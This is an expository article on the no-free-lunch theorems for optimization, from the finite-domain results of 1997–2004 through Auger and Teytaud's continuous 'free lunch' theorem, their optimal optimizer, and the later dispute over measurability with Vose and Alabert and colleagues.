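# Auger and Teytaud's "Continuous Lunches Are Free" and the limits of the no-free-lunch theorems

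## The no-free-lunch theorems for finite search spaces, 1997 to 2004

The no-free-lunch (NFL) theorems concern optimization, the search for inputs that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. In the best-known version, all black-box optimizers, which learn about a problem only by trying points, perform equally well on average over every possible problem on a finite search space. David Wolpert and William Macready circulated this result in 1995 and published it in 1997. Ten years later Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud proved that the equality fails on continuous search spaces, such as an interval of real numbers, if problems are modeled as well-behaved random functions. Researchers still disagree over whether this refutes the earlier theorems or only covers cases outside their scope, and much of the disagreement is about what the finite theorems assume.

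The no-free-lunch idea predates its proof. In their tutorial chapter *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, Whitley and Watson quote a 1991 warning by the computer scientist Greg Rawlins against calling genetic algorithms (search procedures modelled on natural selection) universal. Rawlins argued that a method claimed to optimize every function will only match random search when its performance is averaged over all functions.

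### Black-box optimizers

A problem in this setting is a function f from a finite set X of points to a finite set Y of values. For example, X could be the set of possible schedules for a factory, with f(x) the cost of schedule x. A black-box optimizer is a rule that picks the next point to evaluate using only the points already evaluated and their values. Evolutionary algorithms fit this definition. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) excludes branch and bound because it relies on the cost of partial solutions.

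Many practical optimizers return to points they have already tried. Because this complicates comparisons, Wolpert and Macready counted only distinct evaluations. An optimizer that never evaluates a point twice is non-repeating. Igel and Toussaint (2004) note in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that one can make others non-repeating by adding a database of visited points. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), optimizers that revisit points violate the condition on which the theorem depends.

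A performance measure is any score that depends only on the observed values, such as the lowest value found after m evaluations, so it does not include running time. The requirement that the spaces be finite did not seem like much of a restriction in 1997. Wolpert and Macready observed that digital computers meet it automatically, since they typically represent real numbers with 32 or 64 bits.

### The 1997 theorem

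Take two non-repeating optimizers A and B, a number of steps m, and any sequence of values y = (y₁, …, yₘ). Wolpert and Macready's first theorem says that, summed over all functions from X to Y, the chance of observing y is the same for both:

Σ_f P(y | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, B)

Here P(y | f, m, A) is the probability that A, after m steps on f, has observed exactly the values y in that order. For a deterministic optimizer, this probability is either 0 or 1, so each side just counts functions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) restates the result this way.

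Dividing both sides by the number of functions, |Y|^|X|, shows that if every function is equally likely, the observed values have the same probability law whichever optimizer one runs. A distribution over functions has the NFL property if the probability law of the observed values doesn't depend on the optimizer. Otherwise there is a free lunch, meaning that some optimizer does better on average than another by some performance measure.

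A small case shows why the theorem is true. Let X consist of the points 1, 2 and 3, and let the possible values be 0 and 1. There are eight functions, and 011 denotes the one with f(1) = 0, f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 1. Optimizer A queries point 1 and then point 2. Optimizer B queries point 1, then point 2 if f(1) = 0 or point 3 if f(1) = 1.

| Function | A observes | B observes |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
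| 001 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each pair of values comes from exactly two functions in either column. The optimizers differ on 101 and 110. If the aim is to find a 0 within two queries, only A succeeds on 101 and only B succeeds on 110. But their average performance is the same under every measure, because each measure depends only on the observed pair.

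The general proof repeats this observation by induction on m. Whichever point an optimizer queries first, each value occurs there for exactly |Y|^(|X|−1) functions. The values seen so far don't restrict the values elsewhere, so at any new point the optimizer queries, the remaining functions split evenly among the |Y| possible values. After m steps, each sequence of values therefore comes from |Y|^(|X|−m) functions, which in the example is 2^(3−2) = 2. The equality also holds for randomized optimizers, since these are mixtures of deterministic ones. A second theorem covers functions that change during the search.

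Averaged over all functions, hill climbing, which keeps moving to better neighbouring points, does no better than hill descending or random search, even when the aim is to find a maximum. An optimizer that beats random search on one class of problems must lose to it, on average, on the rest. Two optimizers with equal averages can still differ in how they win and lose. One can beat the other by a wide margin on a particular function and never lose by a wide margin, as long as it loses narrowly on many others. Wolpert and Macready constructed such a pair for functions on three points with three possible values.

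All of this depends on giving every function the same weight. Wolpert and Macready wrote the general case as Σ_f P(y | f, m, A) P(f), where P(f) is the probability that f is the problem at hand. One can read this sum as an inner product that measures how well the optimizer matches the problems it is likely to be given. They chose a uniform P(f) for theoretical more than practical reasons, and already knew that some other distributions give the same equality. Researchers did not characterize those distributions until 2003 and 2004.

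### Sets closed under permutation

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when every function in a set F is equally likely, the NFL property holds for F if and only if F is closed under permutation. This means that F contains every function obtained by shuffling the points of a member's domain. Rowe, Vose and Wright later extended the idea to infinite sets, and in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009) they trace the approach to work by Radcliffe and Surry in 1995.

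Shuffling the points moves values around without changing how often each one occurs. In the three-point example, a function can therefore turn into any other with the same number of 1s and into nothing else. That sorts the eight functions into four classes:

- 000
- 001, 010, 100
- 011, 101, 110
- 111

A closed set is one or more of these classes put together.

The class with a single 1 shows why closure is enough. When a deterministic optimizer queries all three points, two different functions cannot produce the same full sequence of values. As long as the values match, the optimizer queries the same points, so if every value matched, the functions would be identical. The three functions therefore produce three different sequences, each with a single 1. Only three such sequences exist, so every optimizer produces each of them exactly once across the class. Optimizers that stop after the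 same number of queries also produce the same set of shortened sequences. The 1 turns up after two queries on average, whatever the strategy. Igel and Toussaint report the general figure as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) queries when n points count as solutions.

A contrived score is enough to prove the converse. Suppose F contains f but lacks some shuffled version g. Let A query the points in a fixed order, and let B query them in the correspondingly shuffled order, so that B obtains from g the same sequence of values that A obtains from f. The score is 1 for that sequence and 0 for any other. Summed over F, A's score is 1 and B's is 0.

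A more natural example is the set of non-decreasing functions 000, 001, 011 and 111, which contains 001 but neither 010 nor 100. If the aim is to find a 1, a first query at point 3 succeeds for three of the four functions, while a first query at point 1 succeeds only for 111. Because the values never decrease from left to right, an optimizer does best to start at the rightmost point. Shuffling the points would remove this advantage.

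How common are closed sets? The four classes combine into 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions, or about 6%. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, derived the fraction for any finite X and Y:

(2^C − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1), where C = (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! (|Y| − 1)!)

C is the number of possible histograms, each of which specifies how often each value occurs. Each histogram corresponds to one class, so the example had four classes. With eight points and two values, C is only 9, and the fraction is already about 10⁻⁷⁴. For large enough Y, the fraction falls to zero double exponentially as X grows.

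This is weaker evidence against the practical relevance of NFL than the number makes it look. Whitley and Watson object that any particular collection of problems, including the one people actually want to solve, is a vanishingly small share of all possible collections. Igel and Toussaint's argument from structure is better. Suppose that some but not all pairs of points are neighbours, and that a class of problems limits how much a function's value can change between neighbours. If some function in the class has highest and lowest values that differ by more than the limit, the class cannot be closed, because some shuffle makes its highest and lowest points neighbours. A cap on the number of local minima has the same effect if it is below the maximum that the histograms allow.

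Even when a set of functions is not closed under permutation, the only guarantee is that some pair of optimizers differs on some performance measure. That measure may not be one that anyone cares about, and the difference may be tiny. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer".

### Unequal probabilities

The 2001 theorem still assumes that every function in F has the same probability. Igel and Toussaint dropped that assumption in their 2004 paper. They proved that, for an arbitrary distribution P(f), the NFL property holds if and only if functions with the same histogram have the same probability. That probability may differ between histograms. Streeter (2003) independently proved an equivalent condition. The older version remains in use. Sroka (2026), for example, starts from uniform sampling over a closed set to study when averages over that set stop reflecting benchmark results.

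Igel and Toussaint add that a randomly chosen distribution satisfies their condition with probability zero. One can give the same reply to this as to the count of closed sets, since nobody picks problem distributions at random.

The weighted version shows more clearly than the uniform case that observations can be informative even when no optimizer beats another. In the three-point example, we can choose the number of 1s first, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, and then their positions at random. This gives 000 and 111 probability 1/4 each and the other six functions 1/12 each. The condition holds, so no optimizer beats another. Before any query, the chance of a 1 at point 2 is 1/2. After a 1 is observed at point 1, that chance rises to 2/3, but so does the chance of a 1 at point 3, so the information gives no reason to prefer one point over the other.

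Streeter turned this into a general criterion. The NFL property holds exactly when, whatever an optimizer has observed, all the unseen points have the same conditional distribution of values. For a genetic algorithm, this means that two candidates that share 98% of their genetic material are no more likely to have similar scores than two that share 2%. Streeter thought that anyone who rejects such an assumption about their own problems has grounds for ignoring NFL.

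### Random functions and the uniform distribution

Streeter's criterion concerns a function's values at particular points, which are also a natural way to describe functions on larger domains. A random function, meaning one drawn by chance, can be specified by the joint distribution of its values at every finite set of points. In the three-point example, a random function is three random bits, f(1), f(2) and f(3). If all eight functions are equally likely, each combination of bits has probability 1/8 = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, as with three tosses of a fair coin.

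The same factorization works for any finite X and Y. The uniform distribution gives each function probability |Y|^(−|X|), so the values at different points are independent and each is uniform on Y. Past observations therefore give no information about the value at an unseen point. Independence is more than the NFL property requires, as the 2/3 example shows, but presentations of the theorem often treat the two as the same condition. Toussaint's lecture slides *No Free Lunch* (2024) use independent and identically distributed values as the condition, which is narrower than the one Igel and Toussaint proved in 2004.

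On a finite domain, counting functions and drawing each value independently give the same uniform distribution. On the interval from 0 to 1, counting fails because there are infinitely many functions. Streeter pointed out that a uniform distribution over an infinite set of functions is impossible, because any equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. Giving every single function probability zero does not by itself determine a distribution. Values can still be drawn independently at every point in theory, but then the value at 0.5 has no bearing on the value at 0.5000001, and it is hard to think of a practical problem that behaves like that. The finite theorems left open what "all functions equally likely" could mean on an interval, and whether any reasonable reading of it would still have the NFL property.

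## Auger and Teytaud's theorem and their optimal algorithm, 2007 to 2010

There is no uniform distribution over functions on an infinite domain, so anyone who asks whether NFL carries over to such domains must first decide which distributions to consider. In *Continuous lunches are free!* (2007), a paper for the evolutionary computation conference GECCO, Auger and Teytaud treated problems as random functions and asked when these have the NFL property. They extended the work in *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms* (2010) and derived the best possible optimizer for a given distribution and number of evaluations.

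### Countably infinite domains

The simplest infinite domain is the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. On a finite domain, all optimizers perform equally well on average on the functions discussed earlier, which equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, if every position for the 1 is equally likely. Infinitely many positions cannot be equally likely. Some must be likelier than others, and an optimizer does better on average by checking those first. If the 1 is at position n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, an optimizer that checks 1, 2, 3, 4, … needs 2 queries on average, while one that checks 2, 1, 4, 3, … needs 2⅓.

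Auger and Teytaud proved that the natural extension of the NFL theorems fails on countably infinite domains. They also proved that a weaker form holds, since some non-trivial distributions still make all optimizers perform equally. For example, if an independent fair coin toss decides the value at each whole number, every non-repeating optimizer observes a sequence of independent fair tosses, whatever order it visits the points in.

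### Random functions on an interval

Coin tossing seems to work just as well on the interval from 0 to 1. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, joint distributions for the values at every finite set of points define a random function, as long as they agree with one another. For example, the distribution at 0.2 and 0.7 must match the distribution at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 when the value at 0.5 is ignored. Such a random function is called a stochastic process, or a random field when the domain has several dimensions.

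Independent draws pass this consistency test, so a white-noise process, whose values at different points are independent and identically distributed, exists on the interval. Alabert and colleagues point out that it has the NFL property. A constant process, which draws a single random number X and sets f(t) = X at every point t, also has the property, because every optimizer gets X at every evaluation.

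Auger and Teytaud's theorem for continuous domains excludes these two cases with two hypotheses. They proved that a random function does not have the NFL property if it is a measurable process and has what they call a "proper median".

The first condition is that the process is measurable. If the random function is written as f(t, ω), where t is a point in the domain and the random outcome ω determines the function, this means that f is jointly measurable in t and ω. Roughly, one can then integrate f over points, outcomes or both, so its average over part of the domain is well defined.

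White noise fails this condition, and a calculation that Alabert and colleagues use shows why. Suppose that white noise with mean 0 and variance 1 were measurable. Its integral over any stretch from a to b would then satisfy

E[(∫ₐᵇ f(t) dt)²] = ∫ₐᵇ ∫ₐᵇ E[f(s) f(t)] ds dt = 0

The right-hand side is zero because independence makes E[f(s) f(t)] zero unless s = t, and the line s = t has no area. The integral of f over every stretch would therefore be zero, so f would be zero at almost every point. But f has variance 1 at every point, so white noise cannot be measurable.

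Alabert and colleagues proved that, if variances are finite, the only measurable random functions with the NFL property are constant processes. A variation on the same calculation shows why. Under the NFL property, the values at any two points have the same joint distribution as the values at any other two, since one optimizer could begin with the first pair and another with the second. Every pair of values therefore has the same covariance ρ. The average of f over the left half of the interval and its average over the right half each have variance ρ, and their covariance is also ρ, so their difference has variance ρ + ρ − 2ρ = 0. The two averages are therefore equal with probability 1. The same holds for any two stretches of the interval, however short, so f must be constant except on a negligible set of points.

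The proper-median hypothesis then rules out the constant processes. Requiring only an ordinary median, a level that f(t) is equally likely to fall above or below, would not exclude them, because a constant process whose level X follows a bell curve centred on 0 has such a median at every point. Excluding constant processes loses little, since there is nothing to optimize when all points have the same value.

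Excluding white noise is more contentious. Vose's *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (2015) objected that the measurability condition alone decides the result. Alabert and colleagues found a gap in the original proof, though they accept the theorem. Like its finite counterparts, the theorem guarantees only that some pair of optimizers differs on some performance measure. Alabert and colleagues leave open whether a comparable result holds when the only score is the lowest value found. For a particular random function, however, one can often calculate the answer.

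### An example with two evaluations

In a Gaussian process, the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, so a mean and a covariance for each pair of points specify the whole random function. Take a Gaussian process on the interval from 0 to 1 with mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and let the correlation between the values at s and t be

ρ = exp(−|s − t| / 0.1)

Nearby points then have similar values, and the values at points more than a few tenths apart are almost independent. An optimizer gets two evaluations, and its score is the lower of the two values.

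The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. Here the average has mean 0, and the difference between the values is normal with variance 2(1 − ρ), so the expected score is

E[min] = −√((1 − ρ) / π)

The result depends on how far apart the two points are:

| Distance between points | Correlation ρ | Expected lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.990 | −0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.905 | −0.174 |
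| 0.1 | 0.368 | −0.449 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | −0.562 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | −0.564 |

A single evaluation scores 0 on average, and a second one right beside the first barely improves on that. An optimizer that queries 0 and 0.5 does about ten times as well as one that queries 0 and 0.001, and that difference is a free lunch. The formula also covers the theorem's two exceptions, where the choice of points makes no difference. White noise has ρ = 0 for every pair, which gives −0.564, and a constant process has ρ = 1 for every pair, which gives 0.

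This free lunch is modest, because it mostly consists of not evaluating nearly the same point twice. The finite theorems already exclude optimizers that revisit points, and Toussaint suggests that continuous domains would only require replacing "non-revisiting" with something like "non-near-revisiting". The table supports this, since moving the points further apart changes the score by only 0.002 once they are at least 0.5 apart. No fixed pair of points beats the white-noise score.

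An optimizer can beat it by using the first value to choose the second query. Suppose it first queries 0. If the value there is above average, the best second query is as far away as possible. If the value is below average, a closer point is better, since its value will probably be low too. After a first value of −1, the best second query is about 0.04 away and lowers the minimum by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.08 for a distant point. After a first value of −2, the best distance shrinks to about 0.015, and the expected gain is 0.093, compared with 0.008 for a distant point. Averaged over all first values, this strategy scores about −0.59, which no optimizer could achieve on white noise with the same mean and variance.

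### The best optimizer for a known distribution

With two evaluations, one can find the best strategy by working out the best second query for every possible first value. Auger and Teytaud extended this idea to any fixed number of evaluations using Richard Bellman's principle of solving a sequence of decisions backwards from the last. They counted only the evaluations an optimizer makes and ignored the time it spends choosing each point, which is reasonable when each evaluation is an engineering simulation that runs for days.

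Let h be a history, meaning the list of points evaluated so far with their values. Let Vₙ(h) be the expected final score when n evaluations remain and the optimizer makes the best possible use of them. If the score is the lowest value found, then

V₀(h) = the lowest value in h

Vₙ(h) = minₓ E[Vₙ₋₁(h, (x, f(x))) | h]

For each point x that could be evaluated next, the second line averages over the values f(x) might take, given the observations so far and assuming optimal choices from then on. The x with the lowest average is the best next query. By construction, no optimizer has a better expected score under this distribution with this number of evaluations.

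The difficulty is the number of histories. With 100 search points and values rounded to 10 levels, each evaluation multiplies the number of possible histories by up to 1,000, so five evaluations lead to about 10¹⁵. On a real interval there are infinitely many histories, and each needs its own conditional distribution for the unseen values.

Sometimes the problem has enough structure that the recursion is unnecessary. Take the function that returns the squared distance from (x, y) to an unknown optimum (a, b) somewhere in the plane. Evaluate it at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and call the results p, q and r. Expanding the squares gives

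a = (p − q + 1) / 2 and b = (p − r + 1) / 2

For example, if p = 0.73, q = 1.13 and r = 0.13, the optimum is at (0.3, 0.8). The first three evaluations are enough to calculate this location, and the fourth is made there. Yang (2012), in *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch*, cites Auger and Teytaud's demonstration of a four-step search on this function as evidence that some algorithms are better than others. The search is this fast because the optimizer knows everything about the function in advance except the optimum's two coordinates. If it also knew that the optimum was in the unit square, two evaluations, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), would be enough to locate it, because the only other candidate is its mirror image below the square.

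### Approximating the optimizer by tree search

For less convenient distributions, Auger and Teytaud approximated the recursion with a method close to Upper Confidence Trees (UCT), a search technique that had recently made Go programs much stronger. UCT treats the possible histories as a tree in which the optimizer chooses a point at some nodes and the point's value is drawn at random at others. It runs many simulated searches and concentrates on the branches that have gone well, rather than exploring the whole tree.

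Each simulation starts by drawing a function at random from the assumed distribution, restricted to functions that agree with the real observations so far. The program then plays out the remaining evaluations on this imaginary function. At each choice it takes the branch i with the highest value of

rᵢ + C √(log N / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the average reward from earlier simulations through branch i, nᵢ is the number of those simulations, N is the total over all branches at that node, and C is a constant that the user tunes. The first term favours branches with high average rewards, and the second favours branches that the program has rarely tried. At the end of a simulation, the program updates the averages along the path it took. After enough simulations, it makes the real evaluation corresponding to the most visited branch, then starts again from the new history. With unlimited simulations, the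 choices converge to the optimal ones.

The 2010 version was far from practical use. In *Optimal robust expensive optimization is tractable*, which appeared before the journal article, Rolet, Sebag and Teytaud (2009) describe it as "incredibly slow" and say that Auger and Teytaud had tested it only in very specific cases. Teytaud co-wrote both papers, so this criticism is unlikely to be hostile.

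Rolet and colleagues aimed to make the method fast enough to compare with a known limit. They chose a setting where the optimizer receives only comparisons, which show which of two points is better, and not the values themselves. Many evolutionary algorithms work this way, and sometimes only comparisons are available, as when a website learns a user's tastes by offering pairs of options. The restriction also has a theoretical justification. Suppose one judges optimizers by their worst case over a family of functions, and the family stays the same under any stretching or squeezing of the scale of values that preserves their order. Then for any optimizer that uses the values, another that uses only comparisons guarantees the same precision.

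Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so n comparisons can at best narrow the optimum down to a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the domain's volume. In d dimensions, a region of that size is about 2^(−n/d) across. So if the distance to the optimum shrinks like exp(−c·n/d), c cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, in the long run.

The test functions were all copies of the sphere function, which ranks points by their distance to an optimum, with the optimum placed uniformly at random in the unit cube. Two devices kept the tree small:

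- The program compared only points that could still be the optimum. To find them, it simulated a billiard ball bouncing around inside the region that earlier comparisons had left open.
- A node that the program had visited n times could have only n^(1/4) branches, rounded down, so a second option did not appear until the sixteenth visit.

The results came close to the limit in 2, 4 and 8 dimensions with a budget of 10 comparisons, and in 2 and 4 dimensions with 20 or 50. The experiments went up to dimension 10, and each run took at most a few hours on a single processor core. The constant c was almost always above 0.5, whereas Rolet and colleagues give 0.06 as typical for evolution strategies, a common family of evolutionary algorithms. In two dimensions with 20 comparisons, a constant of 0.5 corresponds to a remaining distance of roughly 0.007, and a constant of 0.06 to roughly 0.55.

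That comparison favours the tree search, because it was designed to find the centre of a sphere and ordinary evolution strategies are not. Rolet and colleagues acknowledge that if the real function is not a sphere, there may be no sphere that fits the observed comparisons, which leaves the billiard ball no region to move in. They proposed, as future work, a broader distribution in which a function is the distance to the nearest of several random points. The experiments are good evidence that near-optimal search is computable for a simple, correctly specified distribution, but they don't show how well it works when the distribution is wrong.

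Planning several evaluations ahead is still not standard. Bayesian optimization, a common method for functions that take a lot of time or money to evaluate, usually updates a Gaussian process after each evaluation and picks the next point using a score called an acquisition function. In lectures from the winter of 2024–25, Toussaint described this as a one-step heuristic and the full recursion as intractable.

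## The dispute over measurability, 2009 to 2015

White noise on an interval has the NFL property, but Auger and Teytaud's theorem excludes it by requiring random functions to be measurable. In 2009, Jonathan Rowe, Michael Vose and Alden Wright responded with an NFL theorem that does not require measurability. Vose argued in 2015 that the free lunch results from the measurability requirement alone, and the same year Alabert and colleagues worked out how severely that requirement restricts NFL.

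### An NFL theorem for any domain

Rowe and colleagues thought the language of probability obscured the symmetry behind NFL, and they wanted to separate that symmetry from its use in comparing average performance. Their theorem applies to any domain and any set of values, finite or infinite. It states that a set of functions is closed under permutation exactly when all "efficient" optimizers perform equally well on it. They give both "efficient" and "perform equally well" special meanings.

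On an infinite domain, an optimizer can evaluate infinitely many points and still have some left. For example, an optimizer that queries the whole numbers in the order 1, 2, 3, … reaches every number eventually, but one that queries all the odd numbers first needs a second infinite run for the even ones. Rowe and colleagues make this second run mathematically meaningful by counting steps with ordinals, which continue past infinity. An optimizer is efficient if, on every function, it covers the domain in the shortest possible sequence, which for the whole numbers is a single infinite run.

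To see why the theorem needs this restriction, let F be the set of functions that equal 1 at a single whole number and 0 everywhere else. The optimizer that counts upwards always finds the 1 during its first infinite run. The odds-first optimizer gets only 0s in its first run whenever the 1 is at an even number. The two optimizers therefore produce different collections of sequences, although F is closed under permutation.

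For efficient optimizers, the proof resembles the finite one. Suppose optimizer A gets a complete sequence of values from a function f in F. If we run optimizer B and answer each of its queries with the next value in that sequence, the answers cover the whole domain, because B is efficient, and so define a function h. The function h is a shuffled version of f, so it belongs to F, and B gets the same sequence from h that A gets from f. No optimizer gets the same complete sequence from two different functions, so A and B produce the same collection of sequences over F.

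Since nobody can finish an infinite search, a second theorem in the same paper matters more in practice. It covers scores that depend only on early evaluations, fewer in number than the points in the domain. If F is closed, every optimizer gets the same score, efficient or not. On an interval, this applies to any finite number of evaluations and even to an infinite sequence of them, because an interval has more points than there are whole numbers. The proof replaces each optimizer with an efficient one that makes the same early evaluations and then works through the remaining points in a fixed order.

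A score here can be any function of the collection of observed sequences, which has one sequence for each function in F and counts repeats. Rowe and colleagues never average over this collection. In the whole-number example, the collection after one query contains a single 1 and infinitely many 0s, whichever point the optimizer chose. An average would require a probability for each function. These probabilities cannot all be equal, so under any distribution some first queries are more likely than others to find the 1. Therefore, although F is closed under permutation, no distribution over it has the NFL property.

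Comparing collections can also hide differences that matter to an optimizer. Consider the functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that jump once from 0 to 1. If the jump is equally likely to be anywhere, a query at 0.9 returns 1 with probability 0.9, while a query at 0.2 returns 1 with probability 0.2. But at each point, infinitely many of the functions equal 0 and infinitely many equal 1. These infinities are all the same size, so the collections of results for the two queries are identical. It takes more than one query to show that the set of functions is not closed under permutation. Querying 0.2 and then 0.9 can return 0 followed by 1, but querying them in the reverse order cannot.

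Rowe and colleagues accepted that Auger and Teytaud's conclusion holds for the probabilistic version of NFL, but argued that it owes "more to a failure of the probabilistic framework" than to any lack of symmetry.

### Vose's reply

In 2015, Vose more bluntly called the belief that NFL fails on continuous domains a common misconception and blamed it on measurability, which he called an "artificial constraint". A single function on an interval is measurable, roughly, if the set of points where it exceeds any given level has a well-defined length. Vose proved that if a set of measurable functions from [0, 1] to the real numbers is closed under permutation, every function in it is constant almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of length zero.

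The reason is that shuffling does much more damage on an interval than on a finite domain. Shuffling finitely many points preserves how often each value occurs. But the stretch from 0 to 0.01 has as many points as the rest of the interval, so a shuffle can turn a function that equals 1 on 1% of the interval into one that equals 1 on 99% of it. It can also produce a function for which no percentage exists, and Vose's proof uses this:

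1. Suppose that some f in the set is not constant almost everywhere. Then there is a level q such that f is above q on a set C of positive length, and at or below q on another set of positive length.
2. Choose a non-measurable set S between 0 and 0.5, one to which no length can consistently belong.
3. Shuffle the points so that the values f takes on C land on S and all its other values land outside S.
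4. The new function is above q exactly on S, so it is not measurable. But it belongs to the set, because the set is closed. This is a contradiction.

The third step works only if S has as many points as C. Vose noted that both are uncountable, but this is not quite enough, because the usual axioms of set theory allow uncountable sets with fewer points than an interval. The gap is easy to fill by taking a non-measurable set between 0 and 0.25 and adding every point from 0.25 to 0.5. The result is still non-measurable and has as many points as the whole interval, as does any set of positive length.

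Some sets of measurable functions are closed, such as the set of functions that equal 1 at a single point of the interval and 0 elsewhere. If that point is uniformly random, an optimizer will almost surely sample only 0s however it searches, so this is an NFL situation under anyone's definition.

Vose showed that measurable functions and permutation closure are almost incompatible. Auger and Teytaud had already shown much the same for measurable functions and the NFL property, so the two theorems do not contradict each other. The disagreement is over whether to give up measurability or the NFL property.

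### What measurability leaves

Alabert and colleagues defined NFL as an equality of probability laws. Their 2014 preprint does not discuss the 2009 theorem, which they learned about from the journal's reviewers. In the 2015 journal version, they noted that their definition is not equivalent on infinite domains to the one used in the 2009 theorem, and gave an example.

A random function on the interval can take the value 0 or 1 independently at each point, with equal probability except at one point t₀, where the chance of a 1 is 1/3. Leaving aside events of probability zero, the possible functions are all those from the interval to {0, 1}, a set closed under permutation. But an optimizer that starts at t₀ finds a 1 there with probability 1/3, compared with 1/2 if it starts anywhere else.

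The same thing happens with three points and one biased coin, since all eight functions remain possible but are no longer equally likely. On a finite domain, giving the functions in a closed set equal probabilities restores the NFL property. This is not possible on an interval, because there is no uniform distribution over the functions on it.

White noise and a constant random function are the two continuous NFL examples in the paper, and they are the ends of a range. Let X be a random number and W(t) white noise, independent of each other and both with mean 0 and variance 1. For any ρ from 0 to 1, the random function

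f(t) = √ρ X + √(1 − ρ) W(t)

has the NFL property, and the correlation between its values at any two points is ρ. White noise is the case ρ = 0 and a constant function the case ρ = 1. The correlation cannot be negative. Alabert and colleagues showed that if n random values have variances of at most V and every pair has the same covariance, that covariance is at least −V/(n − 1). On an interval n can be as large as one likes, which pushes the bound up to zero.

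If the random function is also measurable, ρ must equal 1. This gives the main result of Alabert and colleagues, Theorem 3.9, which states that a measurable random function with finite variance and the NFL property is constant. The previous section derived this by comparing averages over different stretches of the interval. Alabert and colleagues instead used Fourier analysis to show that measurability makes nearby values similar on average. For a measurable random function with variance 1, the mean squared difference between f(t) and f(t + u), averaged over t, approaches zero as u does. Under the NFL property, this difference is 2(1 − ρ) for every nonzero u. Since 2(1 − ρ) does not depend on u, it can approach zero only if ρ = 1.

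Here, a process is "constant" if, for each point t, the value f(t) equals the same random number X with probability 1. The exceptional outcomes can depend on t. For example, a function that is 1 at a single uniformly random point and 0 everywhere else has the value 0 at any particular t with probability 1. It therefore counts as a constant process, although none of the functions drawn from it is constant. This cannot happen if the functions are also continuous.

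Theorem 3.5 assumes independence rather than NFL. If a random function is measurable and its values at different points are independent, then its value at almost every point is not random. The values need not have finite variance or share a distribution. For bounded values, the proof uses the same integral calculation that rules out white noise. It extends the result to unbounded values by cutting off the large ones and raising the cutoff. The values can be random only on a set of length zero, for example if coin tosses determine them at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the function is 0 everywhere else. A measurable random function therefore cannot reproduce the independence that the uniform distribution has on a finite domain.

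According to Alabert and colleagues, Auger and Teytaud's proof has a gap because at one point they confuse the randomness of the function with the randomness that an optimizer may use to choose its points. Theorem 3.9 proves the result separately when variances are finite, without the proper-median hypothesis, which Alabert and colleagues found "somewhat artificial".

### When only the lowest value counts

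The NFL property requires equality under every performance measure, but someone minimizing a function usually cares only about the lowest value found. Alabert and colleagues asked what happens if optimizers are equal by that measure alone, and noted that their proof does not cover this case. They also left open the case of noisy functions, where evaluating the same point twice can be useful.

For the lowest value, f must still be constant. The argument below does not come from a published source, but it is short and uses the same similarity between nearby values as Theorem 3.9.

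Suppose that f is measurable and that, after any given number of evaluations, the lowest value found has the same distribution for every optimizer. Let g(t) = arctan f(t). The arctangent is increasing, so it preserves the order of the values of f. It is also bounded, so every average below exists.

1. With one evaluation, the optimizer could choose any point, so g(t) has the same mean μ everywhere.
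2. With two evaluations, it could choose any pair, so E[min(g(s), g(t))] is the same number c for all pairs of distinct points.
3. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. Therefore E|g(s) − g(t)| = 2(μ − c) for every pair.
4. Because g is measurable and bounded, E|g(t + u) − g(t)|, averaged over t, tends to zero as u does. Some pairs of distinct points therefore have transformed values that differ arbitrarily little on average. Since 2(μ − c) is the same for all pairs, it must be zero.

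It follows that g(s) = g(t), and so f(s) = f(t), with probability 1 for every pair of points.

The argument does not require finite variance. Equality under every measure includes equality for the lowest value, so the argument also removes the finite-variance condition from Theorem 3.9, which Alabert and colleagues wrote in their preprint that they had not yet managed to do. If f has a finite mean at every point, the same steps can be applied to f itself, without the arctangent, and it is enough for the *expected* lowest values to be equal.

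This free lunch may be little more than the benefit of not evaluating nearly the same point twice, as in the two-evaluation example. Two sensible optimizers that both spread out their evaluations may therefore not differ noticeably.

### Is measurability a natural requirement?

The theorems are all compatible, because closure under permutation is a symmetry of a set and the NFL property is an equality of probability laws. Measurability is a separate matter again, as a few cases show:

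| Random function | Possible functions closed under permutation | NFL property | Measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1 on the whole numbers, at n with probability 2⁻ⁿ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fair coin tosses at every point of an interval | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, with one biased coin | Yes | No | No |
| A single 1 at a uniformly random point of an interval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Gaussian process from the two-evaluation example | No | No | Yes |

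The probabilistic definition is the relevant one for judging whether one optimizer does better than another on average, because an average needs a distribution. Vose loosely summarized the 2009 theorem as saying that algorithms perform equally well "on average" over a closed set, but he and his co-authors had not proved this for infinite domains.

It is harder to settle whether the distribution should have to be measurable. Alabert and colleagues conceded that the condition looks very restrictive from a purely set-theoretic point of view, but they defended it as natural for an interval, which has an order and a notion of length as well as a large number of points. They also doubted that independent values at every point could model anything real. If the values are normally distributed, for instance, the function almost surely has no minimum, because it is unbounded below.

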